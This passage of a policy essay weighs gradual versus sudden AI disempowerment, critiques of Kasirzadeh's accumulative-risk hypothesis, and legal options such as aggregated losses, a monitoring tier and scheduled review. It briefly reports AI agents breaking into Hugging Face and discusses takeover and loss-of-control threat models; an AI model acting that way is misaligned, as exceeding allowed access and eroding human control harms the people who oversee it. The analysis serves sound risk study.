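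Commentators disagree more about what would cause a slow loss of influence than about whether one is possible. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, worries more about a slow loss than a sudden takeover, because AI agents are still too unreliable to carry out the latter. Most ways of making them reliable involve rebuilding human work around them, much as the driverless taxi company Waymo started in suburbs with new roads and predictable sunshine. Unreliability may not prevent a takeover for long, since OpenAI's agents were capable enough to break into Hugging Face three months before Skorburg wrote.

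*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether today's institutions serve people as well as Kulveit and colleagues assume. If they don't, people may already lack some of the means of correction that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take away. The post also discusses Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), which adds that people delegate more to advanced AI because it is more efficient than they are, and that they lose the skills they would need to resist as they do so.

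### Are the causal chains too speculative?

In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to argue that debates about AI safety consider too few ways a catastrophe could happen. But a longer list of possible causes doesn't show that any of them is likely. The MISTER scenario requires many things to go wrong together. If a scenario depends on five independent events, each with a 70 percent chance of happening, the chance that all five happen is only about 17 percent.

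Kasirzadeh answers that there is no inherent reason to find the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. That may be true, but both could be unlikely. Evidence is also easier to gather for some sudden risks, such as AI help with weapons. Kasirzadeh leaves the computer simulations that might support her hypothesis to future research.

She also considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without any permanent loss to humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic supports the claim that disruption spreads quickly, but not the claim that a collapse would be permanent, because most economies recovered within a few years.

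### Would institutions adapt?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group for describing societies that slide toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that every response in their scenarios makes the problem worse, whereas in history people have organized, fought back and changed how their societies used a technology. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Jedlička is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries, though she does little to explain why they wouldn't last.

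California's unions, which won most of the AI laws they wanted in 2026, are an example of the opposition he means. Kulveit's group could reply that unions have this influence only while employers need workers and politicians need votes. If so, institutions may adapt well to the early stages of AI but badly to the later ones, which is a reason for them to act while they still can.

In the invented calculation, even partial repair would cut the chance of a collapse within 30 years from 37.5 percent to about 13 percent. This assumes the country stops the erosion in year 5, when 5 percent of shocks would cause a collapse.

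Jedlička expects adaptation to involve serious conflict. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people bring about because they expect extremely advanced AI, whether or not it arrives. A legislature that took this seriously would have another slow process to monitor.

### A category with room for everything

Almost any social harm could weaken a society's resilience a little. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) groups the erosion of knowledge, the concentration of power, mass unemployment, the locking in of today's values and people's growing helplessness together as accumulative risks. A developer required to prevent all of them would have no guidance on where to start, and might reasonably work on whichever was easiest to address.

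OpenAI's leaders raised a similar concern in 2023 when they proposed special rules for superintelligence. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* quotes their warning that "we should be careful not to water down the focus" by applying the same standards to much weaker technology. They were not discussing slow harms, but regulators have limited staff in either case. The 36 people who evaluate models for the EU's AI Office could not also monitor every labor market and newspaper in Europe.

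Kasirzadeh partly anticipates this problem. She accepts that not every social risk threatens civilization and limits her hypothesis to "critically significant" ones, but she leaves setting that threshold to other work. Without a threshold, a legislator can't use her distinction to decide which harms to include.

One possible rule would prioritize harms that damage a society's ability to notice and repair other harms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines resilience as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks, and describes current efforts to build it as uneven and largely untested. Epistemic harm would rank high under this rule, because people who can't agree on what is happening will struggle to respond. The loss of skilled staff in hospitals, courts and power companies would also rank high. A fall in the pay of one occupation would usually rank lower,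 even if it caused more suffering.

### The wrong reason to care

That ranking shows a limit of the accumulative argument, under which a slow harm counts only if it could end in catastrophe. If a biased model wrongly rejects a million job applicants, the injustice is large, but it is hard to describe a plausible way for it to lead to the fall of civilization. In the MISTER scenario, discriminatory profiling is part of the background, and the collapse would happen in much the same way without it.

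People who think discrimination or poverty matters in itself may therefore reject this defense. The Noema article *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely and says the foremost concern should be preventing massive, unnecessary suffering from technologies that exist or soon will. On this view, a regulator should deal with biased hiring because it hurts people, and shouldn't have to show first that it endangers humanity. A defense that depends on catastrophe could also backfire. If later research found that societies recover from unemployment fairly easily, the case for treating job loss as a catastrophic risk would disappear, although the unemployed would be no better off.

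Supporters can answer that the two reasons are compatible, and that fear may move legislators to act when sympathy alone would not. This is more an argument about political strategy than about what "catastrophe" means.

### Three ways to change the law

Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that gradual disempowerment is a major danger, but he writes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that he knows of no good proposed solution and that all the known options seem horrible. A new legal definition would not solve the problem either, but it could make developers or governments look for slow harms and perhaps respond before the damage became permanent. Environmental and financial regulation contain precedents for three possible changes.

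| Change | What it could catch | Main cost | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up losses across incidents | Many small thefts or attacks | Very popular products might always exceed the threshold | Limits on the total pollution of a river |
| Create a second tier with monitoring duties only | Job loss, epistemic harm, discrimination, loss of human influence | Data collection, with no guarantee that anyone acts | The EU's monitoring of financial stability |
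| Review the list of risks on a schedule | Any harm, once the evidence is strong enough | Delay, and uncertainty for developers | Regular reviews of American air quality limits |

SB 1047 and the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act both allowed losses to be added together to some extent. Adding up losses would cover many small thefts by one AI agent, but lost wages and biased hiring would still not qualify, because the definitions also limit which kinds of loss and which causes count.

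If a legislature also widened the list of causes, deaths after separate chatbot conversations could count. ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025. If a chatbot with that many users materially contributed to the death of one in ten million of them each year, the total would be 80 deaths, well over California's threshold. The most popular chatbots would then count as catastrophic risks every year, even if they prevented more deaths than they contributed to. A legislature could avoid this by using a death rate or a much higher total, but it would have to choose a different number for each kind of harm.

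The American Clean Water Act offers a possible model for dividing responsibility among companies. For a polluted river, a state calculates how much of a pollutant the water can safely take each day and divides that amount among the sources. This works because scientists can measure the pollutant and estimate the river's limit. Nobody can yet estimate how many lost jobs a labor market can absorb or how much false information a democracy can withstand. A law that added up thefts would be much more practical because stolen money is easy to count.

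US federal rules dating from 1978 also required agencies' environmental reviews to consider the cumulative effects of actions that were minor individually but significant together. The rules did not forbid a project once the total effect grew too large. The White House withdrew them in 2025.

A second tier with monitoring duties is closest to what Kasirzadeh recommends. She wants strict central oversight of the most advanced AI and a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find. She compares these bodies to financial regulators that track risks across the whole system. The European Systemic Risk Board, which the EU created after the 2008 financial crisis, does this for banks and markets. It can issue warnings and recommendations, and authorities that receive a recommendation must follow it or explain why not.

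Monitoring could include discrimination and job loss without a numerical threshold or proof that one developer caused them. Companies could supply data on how customers use their models, and Anthropic already wants governments to require this. The Digital Services Act goes further by requiring large platforms to reduce the risks they find. Monitoring bodies would also need to measure more than output. If AI can hide a decline in people's skills, someone would have to test periodically how well a hospital or ministry works without AI.

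Some of the necessary methods don't exist yet. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not notice small losses of control until they have already given up their authority, and says the concept still needs a formal definition. It also repeats the research priorities of Kulveit and colleagues, which are to distinguish helpful AI assistance from the displacement of human influence, find the tipping points, and measure which remedies work.

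The greater weakness is that a monitoring body may watch a harm grow and do nothing. American financial law tried to prevent this by letting its monitor, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, place large nonbank financial companies under stricter supervision. The council used this power on four companies, but by late 2018 one had won in court and the council had released the other three. An AI law could include a similar power to move a harm from the monitoring tier to the catastrophic one, though companies would resist its use just as strongly.

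Scheduled review of the definitions would be the least burdensome proposal. The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits on common air pollutants every five years, with advice from independent scientists. The agency has often missed the deadline, and environmental groups have had to sue to force reviews. The schedule applies to the limits for pollutants already listed and does not require the agency to add new ones. The agency last added a pollutant, lead, in 1976, after a lawsuit. California's yearly review of SB 53 likewise does not cover the law's list of harms.

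For AI, a review would therefore have to cover the list itself, and somebody would need the authority to change it. The review would also have to compare the present with a fixed starting point. In the invented calculation, the yearly chance of collapse rises by only half a percentage point every five years, so a reviewer who compared each five-yearly result only with the previous one might decide every time that little had changed.

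Monitoring and review would work better together, because the monitoring body could supply the evidence reviewers need to decide. The law would still have to specify what evidence justifies adding a harm. Job loss and epistemic harm might eventually qualify if the test were whether a harm could lead to collapse, but discrimination probably would not, however many people it affected.
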